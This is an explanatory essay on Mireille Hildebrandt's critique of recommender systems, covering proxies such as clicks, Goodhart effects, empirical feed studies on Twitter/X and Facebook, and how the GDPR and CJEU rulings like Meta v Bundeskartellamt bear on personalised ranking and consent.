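# Mireille Hildebrandt on Recommender Systems, Proxies and EU Law

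## Recommender systems and the interests they serve

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, such as posts, products, videos, adverts or search results. Companies usually describe it as a way of finding out what people prefer. In *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* (2022), the Dutch lawyer and philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt argues that many of these systems also help to produce those preferences, because their owners earn more when the software shifts people's preferences towards profitable ones. She thinks EU law can change what the owners find profitable.

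Hildebrandt has been a research professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and in July 2024 she retired from a chair in the science faculty of Radboud University in Nijmegen. Her article continues work that goes back to *Profiling the European Citizen* (2008), which she edited with Serge Gutwirth. In that book, computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists examined what happens when organisations mine databases for patterns and apply them to individuals. In her introduction to the follow-up volume, *Being Profiled* (2018), she wrote that people have to anticipate how machines profile them, and that this affects who they become.

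### How the software chooses

Collaborative filtering, the technique that worries Hildebrandt most, records what each person clicked, watched or bought, finds people with similar records, and offers each of them things the others chose. It needs no information about the items themselves. Someone who watches three videos about baking bread may be offered one about cast-iron pans only because other people who watched the bread videos went on to watch it.

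Content-based filtering uses the content of the items themselves. A legal search engine, for instance, can look for judgments whose text resembles the case at hand. Knowledge-based filtering uses rules from experts in a field, often constraints such as a minimum time between connecting flights. Hybrid systems combine these techniques. The input can be observed behaviour or stated preferences.

*Agentic AI* (2026) describes recommendation on a large platform as a two-step process. The system retrieves a set of candidates from a very large collection, then scores and ranks them, with further layers for safety and content policy. Somebody has to decide what the score rewards. YouTube at first relied mainly on the click-through rate, which is how often people clicked on a video when they saw it. Around 2011–2012 it switched to the time people spent watching and the length of their sessions. This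 switch could lower the ranking of a video that had done well only because of its lurid title, even though neither the video nor viewers' opinion of it had changed.

Hildebrandt uses the term "recommender system" broadly. She includes search engines, streaming services, social media feeds, webshops and platforms for short stays or car rides, and she expects the same techniques in energy grids and connected cars. She also includes behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on people's past behaviour. This is important to her argument because it makes it much harder to discuss the quality of the recommendations without discussing who pays for the service.

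Hildebrandt does not want to abolish recommender systems, and concedes that without them neither people nor organisations could cope with the amount of information online. The economists Budzinski and Stöhr, in *Regulating recommender systems*, also call some pre-selection a functional necessity, and credit personalised systems with matching preferences better. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power* (2026), the legal scholar Jens-Uwe Franck and the economist Martin Peitz argue that an unfiltered list is generally no useful standard of comparison, because selecting and ordering are part of what the platform provides. Hildebrandt would accept that. In her view even a well-designed recommender is biased by definition, since relevance always depends on a purpose, a context and a person. Because no ranking is neutral, the remaining question is whose purposes a ranking serves.

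### Relevant for whom?

Hildebrandt distinguishes four parties. Sellers and advertisers have something to offer. Publishers, in which she includes websites, search engines and social media, host the recommendations and sell the space. Intermediaries negotiate between the publishers and the other parties. End-users receive the recommendations. In *RecSys and the Issue of Proxies* (2022), a lecture she gave in Hamburg that February, she added the developers, whose design decisions limit what the other parties can later do. One large platform often fills several of these roles.

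When a company says its recommendations are relevant, Hildebrandt asks whether they are relevant for the consumer, the advertiser who pays, or the publisher and intermediary who profit. She still takes this approach. *Mireille Hildebrandt over recht, de rechtstaat, kunstmatige intelligentie en ethiek* (Baijens, 2026) lists three questions she asks about any innovation: whose problem it solves, whose problem it leaves unsolved, and for whom it creates a new problem.

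A scoring rule from Franck and Peitz shows how much can hang on the answer. Suppose a platform gives each offer the score

*s* = *v* − α*p*

where *v* is the platform's estimate of what the offer is worth to the user, *p* is the price, and α is a number the platform picks. Take two hotel rooms. Room A is worth €150 to a traveller and costs €100; room B is worth €160 and costs €130. With α at 1 the platform ranks by the traveller's net gain, and A wins by 50 to 30. With α at 0 it ignores price, and B wins by 160 to 150.

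Franck and Peitz connect α to λ, the weight the platform puts on the consumer's gain relative to the seller's. If all sellers have the same costs, α = 2 − 1/λ. Full weight on the consumer (λ = 1) gives α = 1, and equal weights (λ = ½) give α = 0. Extending the formula to λ below ½ makes α negative, so that a higher price *improves* an offer's rank. At λ = ⅓, room B beats room A by 290 to 250. The traveller sees B at the top of the list but cannot tell which weight put it there, and the steering is hard to notice because B is a good room.

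### Following one advert

For example, a shoe shop might pay an intermediary to advertise running shoes on a news site. The intermediary runs a system that developers have built to predict, say, which visitors will click on which advert, and it holds the behavioural data that the system uses. The news site sells the space and lets the intermediary track its visitors, which supplies much of the data. When a reader opens an article about the weather, the system compares the reader's record with those of other people, and the shoe advert appears.

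The shop pays, and the site and the intermediary gain whether or not the shoes are any good. The shop gains if the reader buys. The reader may also gain if they already wanted shoes, and otherwise contributes data and attention. In her Hamburg lecture, Hildebrandt described behavioural adverts as recommendations *to advertisers* that affect web visitors, much as a medical system advises the doctor while the patient bears the consequences. On that description, the reader is hardly a customer of the system. The reader's options come from decisions that other people made earlier, and Hildebrandt wrote in her slides that end-users "often have no idea" of this.

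The shop does not see much of the process either. *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026), from the European Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, found that advertisers and publishers still lack the information to decide sensibly where to spend their resources, even when they want to keep their budgets away from fraud and disinformation. The intermediary can see the process, but the advertisers who pay for it, like the people they target, cannot see all of it.

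### Perverse incentives and hidden persuaders

Hildebrandt calls the incentives in this market perverse because they produce the opposite of what people would expect from a trustworthy recommender. People expect the system to adjust its recommendations to their preferences, but the platform profits from changing those preferences in ways that raise its revenue. She says such systems serve two masters, the end-user and the service provider.

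A recommender system shows a person the item most likely to get a response. The person responds partly because that item was on the screen and others were not. The system records the response as evidence of what the person likes, although a click is only a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for liking, and the next recommendations lean further the same way. When several items would do about equally well, the operator has a commercial reason to show the one that pays better, for example because its advertiser offers a higher fee per sale. After enough rounds, the record contains a taste that the system helped to make, even if nobody intended this.

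She compares the business to the one that the American journalist Vance Packard described in *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957). Packard wrote about "motivational research", which psychoanalysts, behaviourists and consultants sold to companies as a way to steer the irrational unconscious of shoppers and voters. In Hildebrandt's view, the claims were mostly unsubstantiated, and the researchers really persuaded the advertisers instead. She sees targeted recommendation as a direct successor. She cites two companies that have pulled back. Procter & Gamble cut its digital advertising budget heavily and reported 10% more reach a year later. The New York Times stopped behavioural advertising in Europe when EU data protection law tightened in 2018, then reported higher advertising revenue. These cases are only suggestive, because neither company could observe what would have happened had it carried on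 as before, and a famous newspaper can sell its space in ways that a small site cannot.

The comparison with Packard is also hard to reconcile with her main thesis, because if targeting mainly fools advertisers, it is unclear how it could be reshaping what everyone else wants. Hildebrandt has two answers. The first, which she takes from Packard, is that a society in which powerful people treat others as material for manipulation has a moral problem whether or not the manipulation succeeds. The second, which seems better, is that a system can do damage even if it fails to do what its sellers promise. An advertising system may be poor at making people want shoes, but the pursuit of clicks that funds it may still determine which news they see.

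### Where the argument applies

Hildebrandt limits her claim to systems that combine recommending with a business model of persuasion. A law firm's internal search tool, with no adverts and nothing to sell, would fall outside it. She also separates advertising on the big platforms from film or music recommendations by dedicated services such as Netflix or Spotify, and expects the skewed incentives to matter more where a company has a near-monopoly. Her main reason is that a dominant platform becomes the gatekeeper of information, and users don't know what recommendations they are missing. She puts less stress on their inability to leave.

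Economic theory gives some reason to doubt that competition solves the problem. In *Recommendation Power and Competition*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) model goods whose quality buyers discover only by using them. A monopolist in their model may recommend purchases that leave buyers and sellers together worse off. Under certain conditions, two competing firms both make such recommendations, although this bias disappears if their products differ enough. Purchase advice differs from a social media feed, but the model fits Hildebrandt's position that market power worsens the incentives without being their source.

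### More than two masters

In *Recommendation Power* (September 2026), Franck and Peitz use independent advice as a benchmark and list fifteen other objectives that may lead a platform to depart from it.

| Aim | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value | Earning from other sellers' transactions; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from end-users; sponsored recommendation; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
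| Future value | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; making users dependent on the platform's ecosystem; preserving its position as gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; platform integrity and safety |

The first two rows largely support Hildebrandt. Eleven of the fifteen objectives concern value for the platform now or later, including the ones she writes about, which are sponsorship, advertising space and engagement. The rows also refine her account by showing that the provider's own interests can conflict. A feed full of sponsored posts earns money now but may drive users away later. Knowing that a system serves the provider's interest is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

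The last row complicates the argument, because a platform that demotes a dangerous product or a video encouraging self-harm may depart from what a user would have picked, yet few people would call the motive perverse. A gap between the user's wishes and the ranking therefore proves little by itself. Franck and Peitz similarly argue in their October paper that the same practice can serve different purposes, and that a difference in ranking does not reveal the reason for it. The interests a recommender serves also do not always conflict. Pires (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cites research by Donnelly and colleagues in which some personalisation left every party better off than a plain list of bestsellers did.

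Another gap between the two accounts is that Hildebrandt claims recommender systems change people's preferences, while most of Franck and Peitz's fifteen objectives require a platform only to steer choices. Putting the more expensive hotel room first changes which room the traveller books, but can leave the traveller's taste in hotels unchanged. The list gives good support to the claim that platforms steer choices. Hildebrandt's stronger claim needs evidence about what happens to people over time, which a list of motives cannot provide.

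### The law in outline

Hildebrandt looks to law for a remedy because she thinks law creates markets and can therefore change the incentives within them. Four bodies of EU law are relevant to her argument. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, determines when and for what purposes organisations may process personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022 but still a draft when she wrote, sets duties for online platforms, such as explaining how their recommender systems work. EU consumer law protects people from unfair practices and unfair contract terms when they deal with businesses. Hildebrandt does not analyse it separately in the 2022 article, but she discusses it in a 2018 essay and a September 2022 lecture. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk and places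 its heaviest requirements on providers of high-risk systems.

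## Proxies: why a click is not a preference

Developers rely on proxies such as clicks because they cannot measure liking directly. Hildebrandt's argument about these proxies has five steps:

1. Developers must turn a purpose, such as showing people what they like, into a task that a computer can carry out.
2. The task needs proxies, and choosing a proxy means choosing one interpretation of the purpose over others.
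3. No proxy is identical with what it stands for.
4. Whoever pays for the system influences which proxy the developers choose.
5. Once the system uses a proxy as a target, people change their behaviour, and past data become a worse guide to future data.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is the boldest, and it has the least evidence behind it.

### From liking to a number

Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, in which a program learns if its performance at a task, according to some measure, improves with experience. In Mitchell's example, the task is playing checkers, the measure is the percentage of games won, and the experience is practice games. Winning needs no proxy because the rules of checkers determine who has won, but no rules determine whether a recommendation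 was good. Developers may want to give people what they like, need or want, which Hildebrandt points out are three different things, and they have to decide which records will count as success.

Hildebrandt's example is a count of how many people like long hair. Somebody must first decide what counts as long hair, which may differ for men, women and dogs, and then what counts as liking, which is harder. Clicks on a thumbs-up icon are easy to count, but she calls them a very remote proxy. People disagree about what liking is, and a developer can't resolve that disagreement and can only pick one meaning and build it in. When a company pays workers to label its training data, they apply that meaning thousands of times, and nothing in the finished dataset shows that the labels depend on an interpretation.

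Hildebrandt takes some of her examples from medicine. The slides for her June 2022 lecture, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architecture*, describe doctors who document treatment with insurance codes and often choose a code that gets them paid. A diagnostic system that learns from those records partly learns what insurers reimburse. Her 2019 article describes a system for deciding which pneumonia patients to send to hospital. The system was accurate on its data, but it would have been dangerous in use because it classed asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk. Doctors saw at once that this was wrong. They routinely hospitalised such patients, who may have done better for that reason.

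Developers cannot remove the interpretation by trying harder. Mitchell holds that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything new. Hildebrandt pursued the point in a 2021 chapter, *The Issue of Bias*, and in a talk on the "framing powers" of machine learning. According to a summary from her Brussels research group, LSTS, she regards the bias in design decisions as productive and asks how it relates to unfair or unlawful bias. Her complaint is therefore about developers and companies that forget or conceal that they made these decisions.

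### Treating the click as the real thing

Hildebrandt describes an inversion of the proxy relation, in which the measured behaviour becomes the basic fact and the concept becomes a vague label for it. Someone who reasons this way might say that a click is a real event, not a stand-in for anything, and that "liking" is perhaps only a loose word for a pattern of clicks. Hildebrandt traces the inversion to behaviourism, the school of psychology associated with Pavlov, Watson and Skinner. On her account, behaviourists start from the modest claim that researchers have access only to what they can observe, and slide into the much stronger claim that only what they can observe exists or matters.

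She replies that even a "raw" click results from a decision about what to record. Someone may click out of curiosity, by mistake, or to find out what an opponent is saying, and the log contains the same entry each time. In her lecture she compared a proxy to a map, which helps people only if they remember that it leaves things out.

The charge of behaviourism goes too far as a description of what engineers believe. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) cites a workshop where 18 experts across seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already ask users about individual posts and use predictions of their answers in ranking. Engineers would not bother with this if they thought a click was the same thing as a preference. Hildebrandt partly concedes the point. She writes that people who work on micro-targeting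 probably know their data are only proxies, but have no interest in saying so because the admission would deflate the business that pays them. The charge applies better to the systems' objectives, since the same experts' platforms still rank mainly by engagement.

### A thousand showings

A survey that Hildebrandt cites gives some support to the fourth step, that payment influences the choice of proxy. In *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, Jesse and Jannach (2020) observe that academic researchers mostly try to help users find relevant items, while companies may also include price and profit in the ranking.

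The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Hildebrandt. A platform can show item A or item B. People click on A 10% of the time they see it and on B 8% of the time. An advertiser pays €0.20 for a click on A and €0.50 for a click on B. The platform ranks by expected revenue, so it gives B 900 of the next 1,000 showings.

| Measure | A | B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per showing | 10% | 8% | A |
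| Expected revenue per showing | 0.10 × €0.20 = €0.02 | 0.08 × €0.50 = €0.04 | B |
| Total clicks in 1,000 showings | 10 | 72 | B |
| Clicks divided by showings | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 72 ÷ 900 = 8% | A |

A system that only adds up clicks would record a preference for B of about seven to one, although people were slightly less likely to click on B when they saw it. A competent engineer would divide each item's clicks by the number of times it was shown, which would rank A above B.

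That corrects the count, but it doesn't show that people like what they click on. Suppose the platform asked people afterwards, and 30% of those who clicked on A were glad they had, against 60% for B. Then A pleases 3 people per 100 showings and B pleases 4.8, so B was the better recommendation after all, and the ranking that suited the advertiser also suited the reader. If the two survey figures were swapped, A would be clearly better, even though the click data would be the same.

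Nobody's taste changes anywhere in this example, yet a commercial decision ends up in the records looking like a preference.

### People who expect to be profiled

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern wrote about British universities. As Hildebrandt retells the case, careers came to depend on publications and citations, so researchers repeatedly published the same content with slight changes. New journals appeared to take the extra articles. Nobody could read them all, so everyone relied even more on citation counts. Few of these people needed to cheat, and they gradually came to equate a strong publication record with quality.

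Hildebrandt thinks something similar happens to people who use recommender systems. Her 2019 article borrows the sociological idea of double contingency, which holds that when two people interact, each has to anticipate how the other will anticipate them, and neither can be certain. She argues that people also anticipate how machines profile them, mostly by intuition, and that this can change their behaviour even when they guess wrong. For instance, someone might stop opening videos about a relative's illness because they know the feed will fill up with them, and the log would then suggest that they were losing interest in a subject they still care about deeply.

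This threatens an assumption that most machine learning relies on. If *P* is the distribution of what people see and how they respond, a system that learns from past data works well only if

*P*(future) ≈ *P*(past)

When people respond to being profiled, using the system changes *P*. More data and better mathematics won't fully solve the problem, because no system can train on data that don't exist yet.

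How much damage this does depends on how fast people change, and Hildebrandt gives no figures for that. A system that is retrained every night will always be slightly out of date, but it may still be good enough to sell adverts. Her 2019 article also cites David Wolpert's theorem that no learning algorithm is guaranteed to do best on new data. But the theorem concerns performance across all possible problems, so it doesn't show how regular human behaviour is in practice.

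Hildebrandt says that using a proxy as a target traps people in a loop of recycled preferences, which would make their future behaviour more similar to their past behaviour. But she also says that people will stop liking what the system expects them to like, which would make it less similar. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times, but she doesn't say when to expect which, so almost any data would fit her account.

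Hildebrandt writes that asking for "the data that proves my point" misunderstands her point, because data are never the same as what they represent. This seems a fair defence of the third step, since no dataset could prove that clicking and liking are the same thing, or that they aren't. But the fifth step is a prediction about how people behave, so researchers can check it.

### Does targeting work or not?

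Hildebrandt's doubts about targeting are in tension with her claim that it shapes preferences. This tension appears both in the comparison with Packard and in her prediction that trying to create, predict and target preferences on a massive scale "will not work in the long run".

Hildebrandt gives her most direct answer in *Profiling and the Autonomous Subject in Private Law* (2022), the slides of her September lecture. One slide addresses nudge theory, the idea that designers can steer people by exploiting predictable irrationality. She argues that it doesn't work, because of the Goodhart effect and because human behaviour is not predictable in the longer run. She also argues that it causes harm through short-term manipulation, unpredictable side effects, and the confusion and distrust it leaves behind. Her article treats the targeting it criticises as a mixture of nudge theory and machine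 learning, so these objections apply to that targeting too.

This removes the contradiction, but it is hard to reconcile with the same slides' definition of personalisation as "creating the preferences you mine", which suggests that the owner gets the preferences it is after. If the effects are brief and unpredictable, they support only a weaker claim, that these systems disturb people's preferences and steer some of their choices. Relying on the long run also overlooks the fact that a company can make a great deal of money from one short run after another.

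Hildebrandt's evidence that targeting fails is thin. The two company cases lack a comparison, and their figures are rather remote proxies for effectiveness. Procter & Gamble's figure was for reach, the number of people who see an advert, whether or not it persuades them. The New York Times reported what advertisers paid, which depends on what they believe, and on her own account the industry mainly fools them.

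In the lecture, Hildebrandt also cites a meta-analysis of nudging from the journal PNAS. In her summary, changing the structure of a choice had more effect than providing information or helping people keep to their intentions. This is odd support for the view that nudging does not work, although she adds that the meta-analysis found moderate publication bias, meaning that positive results were more likely to be published. Maximilian Maier and colleagues later reanalysed the data in the same journal and concluded that no evidence for nudging remained after adjusting for that bias. Their reanalysis strengthens Hildebrandt's case against enthusiasts for nudging, but it also weakens her claim about short-term manipulation. And an average over many kinds of nudge is little evidence about a feed that selects items for the same person every day for years.

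### Would better measures help?

One remedy for bad proxies is to find better ones, as Stray (2021) proposed for political conflict in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*. Platforms would continuously monitor polarization, for example with the "feeling thermometer", a survey question about how warmly people feel towards each political side. They could use the results to evaluate product features, and might need to build them into the ranking objective so that the system does not create conflict as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

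Hildebrandt replies in a single sentence that fixing the Goodhart effect with better metrics may make the problem worse, presumably because a new target invites new adaptation. This objection applies unequally to the two parts of Stray's proposal. If a platform surveys a random sample of users and the answers do not affect their feeds, those users have little reason to adapt, although managers whose bonuses depend on the result might. The danger is greater when the platform uses the score in its ranking. Hildebrandt also allows in her own article that better proxies can mitigate the problem, provided that developers attend to economic incentives and drop their naive assumptions about behaviour, so her disagreement with Stray seems smaller than her reply suggests.

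Several studies have since compared what people engage with and what they say they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the platform's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users rated every post in random order, without knowing which set it came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The study was an audit with a survey and did not change anyone's feed.

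The preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reports that users rated engagement-ranked posts slightly higher overall than chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), but rated the political posts in the engagement-ranked set 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological set. The engagement ranking also selected posts that expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, so for political posts the proxy favours the engagement ranking while users' stated preferences favour the chronological one. For posts in general, the proxy and stated preferences roughly agree, a less dramatic result than Hildebrandt's account might suggest. The study left out adverts, so it cannot test her claim about who pays.

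Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty posts for each user by what the user said they wanted. Anger and partisanship fell. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This supports Hildebrandt's caution, because it shows that a survey answer is also a proxy with side effects. The researchers then made a small change whose results support Stray's case. They broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, and hostility fell sharply without readers seeing more posts from their own side.

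Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap on the same platform, by then called X. They asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring or tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the ranking promoted tended to go against them (−0.15). Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well. Posts they replied to fitted poorly, and for Democrats slightly contradicted their values, perhaps because people reply in order to argue. Replies were under 7% of the engagement recorded, yet X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The individual engagement data came from only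 149 people, and the proposed loop, in which arguing with posts brings more posts to argue with, has not been tested. If the pattern holds, replies are a much worse proxy for people's values than likes or reposts, even though X weights them heavily.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of better measures in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for about six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension rearranged the posts. One alternative promoted posts that software had scored as compassionate or well reasoned and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

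| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Change |
|---|---|
| Polarization index | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own and other party (100-point scale) | −1.5 points |
| Users' reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The effects are small, though the 1.5 points sound larger when the authors equate them with about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarization. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the other side. The worse user experience came mainly from adding news and from posts that challenged political stereotypes. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without a significant drop in user experience.

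For Hildebrandt the results are mixed. Ranking changed attitudes slightly over several months, which supports her view that feeds influence people and counts against the idea that such influence soon fails. Ranking for a different target improved the intended outcome and did not worsen polarization. The increase on X suggests that the platform's existing ranking was not maximising the time people spent there, so commercial pressure can't explain every design choice.

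But the experiment could not test her main worry, because it changed the feeds of a few thousand people on desktop computers, and the people who write the posts had no reason to notice. If a whole platform rewarded compassionate-sounding posts, writers would learn to produce them. Stray and colleagues expect that to help, because politicians and journalists would have a reason to be more constructive. Hildebrandt would expect many of them to learn what the software counts as compassion. To find out who is right, a platform would have to change its ranking for everyone.

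### Agonistic machine learning

In her 2019 article, Hildebrandt argues that a company or government that bases decisions on machine learning should have to explore and enable other ways of turning the same person, action or event into data and modelling it. This proposal, which she calls agonistic machine learning, does not depend on finding the right measure. The word "agonistic" comes from democratic theorists such as Chantal Mouffe, who see continuing disagreement as part of a healthy democracy. Hildebrandt contrasts agonistic machine learning with "agnostic" machine learning, the belief that the software is neutral.

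The proposal rests on Hildebrandt's view that there are always several ways of computing the same person, sometimes radically different ones, and that treating one of them as the truth reduces people's room to become someone else. She does not claim that people are calculable except for a small mysterious core that computers cannot reach. Rival models would keep the choice between ways of computing a person visible. She thinks the people affected should have a say in the design, partly because they know things that the designers don't. She also borrows rules from the researchers Hofman, Sharma and Watts: developers should disclose the design choices they tried, report performance on several measures, and register a design in advance if they want to claim that they have confirmed anything.

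The Twitter audit gives an idea of how this might look. The researchers modelled each user in three ways, by what they engaged with, whom they followed, and what they said they wanted, and got three different timelines. Hildebrandt's proposal would let users and critics test such models against each other as part of designing the feed.

Hildebrandt says little about who would build the rival models or what should happen when they conflict. A model trained on a reader's clicks may promote the angriest posts, while one trained on the same reader's survey answers would remove most posts from the other political side. Neither is obviously right, and a formula for choosing between them would be another proxy, which is why she calls the choice political. A platform also has little reason to pay for a rival to the model that earns its revenue, so someone with the power to require rival models would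 have to do so.

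## Choice architecture and data protection law

For Hildebrandt, that someone is the legislature. She argues this using the term "choice architecture", which comes from nudge theory, although she rejects that theory's view of human behaviour.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "choice architecture" in *Nudge* (2008). In one of their examples, the order of the dishes in a cafeteria affects what people eat, so whoever sets out the food influences their choices, intentionally or not. A nudge is a feature of such a setting, such as fruit placed at eye level, that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or much changing what the options cost. Thaler and Sunstein want governments and employers to use nudges to help people make choices that they themselves would consider better.

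Hildebrandt objects to designers who influence people "behind their back" when they could involve those people in the design. She keeps the term "choice architecture" but redefines it using two other ideas. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an environment offers a creature. A kitchen chair, for example, offers a seat to an adult but not to a newborn. The economist Amartya Sen wrote about capabilities, meaning what a person is really able to do or be. A bicycle gives mobility only to someone who can ride it. For Hildebrandt, a choice architecture is what an environment allows particular people to choose, given their capabilities. The environment may be a building, software or a body of law.

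Suppose a video app has a switch that turns off personalisation, but the switch is four menus deep and has an obscure label. Every user formally has the option, but in Hildebrandt's revised sense the app offers it almost only to patient adults who read the language well.

### Law as an architecture for companies

Hildebrandt treats law as a choice architecture for platforms, whereas most writing on choice architecture is about what platforms do to their users. In her Hamburg slides, she describes the EU legislature as framing companies' choices to protect the choices of people in the EU.

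She thinks companies need this partly because of dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise have made. A typical one is a bright "accept" button next to a pale link to "more options". Hildebrandt attributes their spread to competition. If luring people is profitable and no rule forbids it, a company that holds back may fear that its rivals will drive it out of the market. A rule that binds all of them removes that fear, so she tells developers that law can relieve them of a pressure as well as restrict them. She calls such manipulation "subliminal", which is often the wrong word, because anyone who looks for the pale link can see it and the design relies on most people not looking.

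Her view that law creates markets, and can therefore change their incentives, rests on how legal acts work. When a registrar declares two people married, the declaration itself makes them married, rather than causing a marriage in the way that rain causes a flood. Philosophers call the result an institutional fact, and Hildebrandt counts property, contracts and markets among such facts. Without contract law, whether an advertiser got what it had paid for would depend on which party was stronger. She expects that if courts upheld contracts obtained by fraud, markets would soon stop working or turn into systems of patronage.

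This is a good answer to anyone who sees the advertising market as a natural order that regulation disturbs, but it doesn't show that a given rule will have the intended effect. The Goodhart effect applies to Hildebrandt's remedy too, because companies respond to rules much as Strathern's academics responded to citation counts. If tracking is lawful once someone has clicked "accept", companies will become very good at obtaining that click, and the click will become weaker evidence that anyone agreed.

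She also expects EU rules to change systems elsewhere. She relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that international companies find it cheaper to follow strict EU rules everywhere than to redesign their processes for each jurisdiction. Her own example of the New York Times is evidence against this, because the newspaper stopped behavioural advertising only in Europe.

### Is law more open than a nudge?

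Hildebrandt prefers law to nudging because legal rules are explicit, enforceable and contestable. A democratic legislature writes them in ordinary language, which always allows more than one reading, so people can dispute their meaning in court.

The contrast is too neat, because law also steers people with fines, taxes and defaults. The GDPR requires companies to choose protective default settings, and someone who benefits from one may never learn that it exists. Defenders of nudging add that a nudge need not be secret. Thaler and Sunstein hold that a government should not use a nudge that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. In a 2015 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues told people that the preselected answers on a form about end-of-life care were there to influence them, and the answers still did.

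The remaining difference lies more in the institutions around a rule than in how the rule affects people's minds. Someone harmed by a breach of the law can cite its text and go to court, but someone who dislikes their feed can do so only if the law gives them a text to cite and a court to hear them.

Going to court is slow, though. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, a woman complained in October 2018 to a German regulator about her credit record, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in December 2023. The customer in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) had held a final, enforceable ruling in her favour since October 2019 and was still trying to get it enforced.

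### Force of law and force of technology

A speed limit has what Hildebrandt calls force of law, because drivers can break it and risk a fine, whereas a speed bump has force of technology, because it slows everyone, including ambulances, and drivers can't contest it. She says the GDPR has only force of law. Companies can disobey it, and how many do depends on whether they accept its norms as right and whether regulators enforce them.

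In *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk*, Hildebrandt (2020) distinguishes "legal by design" from her own "legal protection by design". The first means writing the law into software so that nobody can break it. The second means building systems so that people can use their rights in practice and contest what the system does. An app that deleted every post its software classed as unlawful would be an attempt at legal by design, and it would leave no room to argue that the software was wrong. An app that kept tracking off until the user chose it, recorded why it showed each item and let people challenge the result would come closer to legal protection by design.

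### One feed under the GDPR

The person in the earlier example who watches videos about baking bread uses a free app. The app uses collaborative filtering, based on records of what people watch and for how long, and mixes in sponsored videos about cast-iron pans.

The records are personal data if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the viewer, which is easy here because the viewer has an account. Hildebrandt notes that companies will often be able to identify viewers without an account by linking behavioural data to other data. Predicting the viewer's interests from the records is profiling. The company that runs the app is the controller because it decides why and how to process the data. An outside firm that only wrote the ranking software is not a controller, though Hildebrandt expects controllers to pass their duties on by demanding software that lets them comply.

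The company also needs one of the six legal bases listed in the GDPR. Hildebrandt concentrated on two, consent and legitimate interest, and warned companies not to take either for granted. A company cannot rely on a legitimate interest if the person's own interests and rights outweigh it. Consent has to be informed and as easy to withdraw as to give.

In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU largely supported her view. Meta had been combining what people did on Facebook with data from its other services and from outside websites. It argued, among other things, that it needed the data to perform its contract with users, a ground that applies only if the processing is objectively indispensable. The judges accepted that personalised content is useful to users but said it did not appear necessary, since Meta could offer an equivalent service without it. They left the final check to the German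 court. They were firmer in rejecting legitimate interest as a ground for personalised advertising. Even on a free service, they held, users cannot reasonably expect such advertising without their consent, so their rights outweigh the company's interest in financing itself through it.

How far the ruling reaches is debatable. *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* points out that the court defined the processing at issue as the use of data from Meta's other services and from outside sites. The bread viewer's feed might use only data from inside the app, in which case the ruling may not cover it.

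Another part of the judgment could affect ordinary feeds more. The GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal things like health, religion or political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The CJEU held that visits to websites can reveal such information, and that it doesn't matter whether the information concerns the user or someone else. If a company collects sensitive data together with other data and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A platform that records everything its users watch will find it hard to avoid collecting sensitive data.

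### Consent at a price

Hildebrandt could imagine people freely agreeing to relevant recommendations. She thought they would probably not agree to ones made mainly for the company's benefit unless the company used undue influence, such as making a free service conditional on consent to extra processing.

The CJEU partly agreed. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but it has to prove that users gave it freely, and its dominance counts against it. Users must be able to refuse particular kinds of processing without giving up the service, and the company must offer them an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta made use of the option to charge a fee. According to Lawyers Week, from 6 November 2023 Facebook remained free only for users who consented to personalised advertising, while others could pay for a subscription without it.

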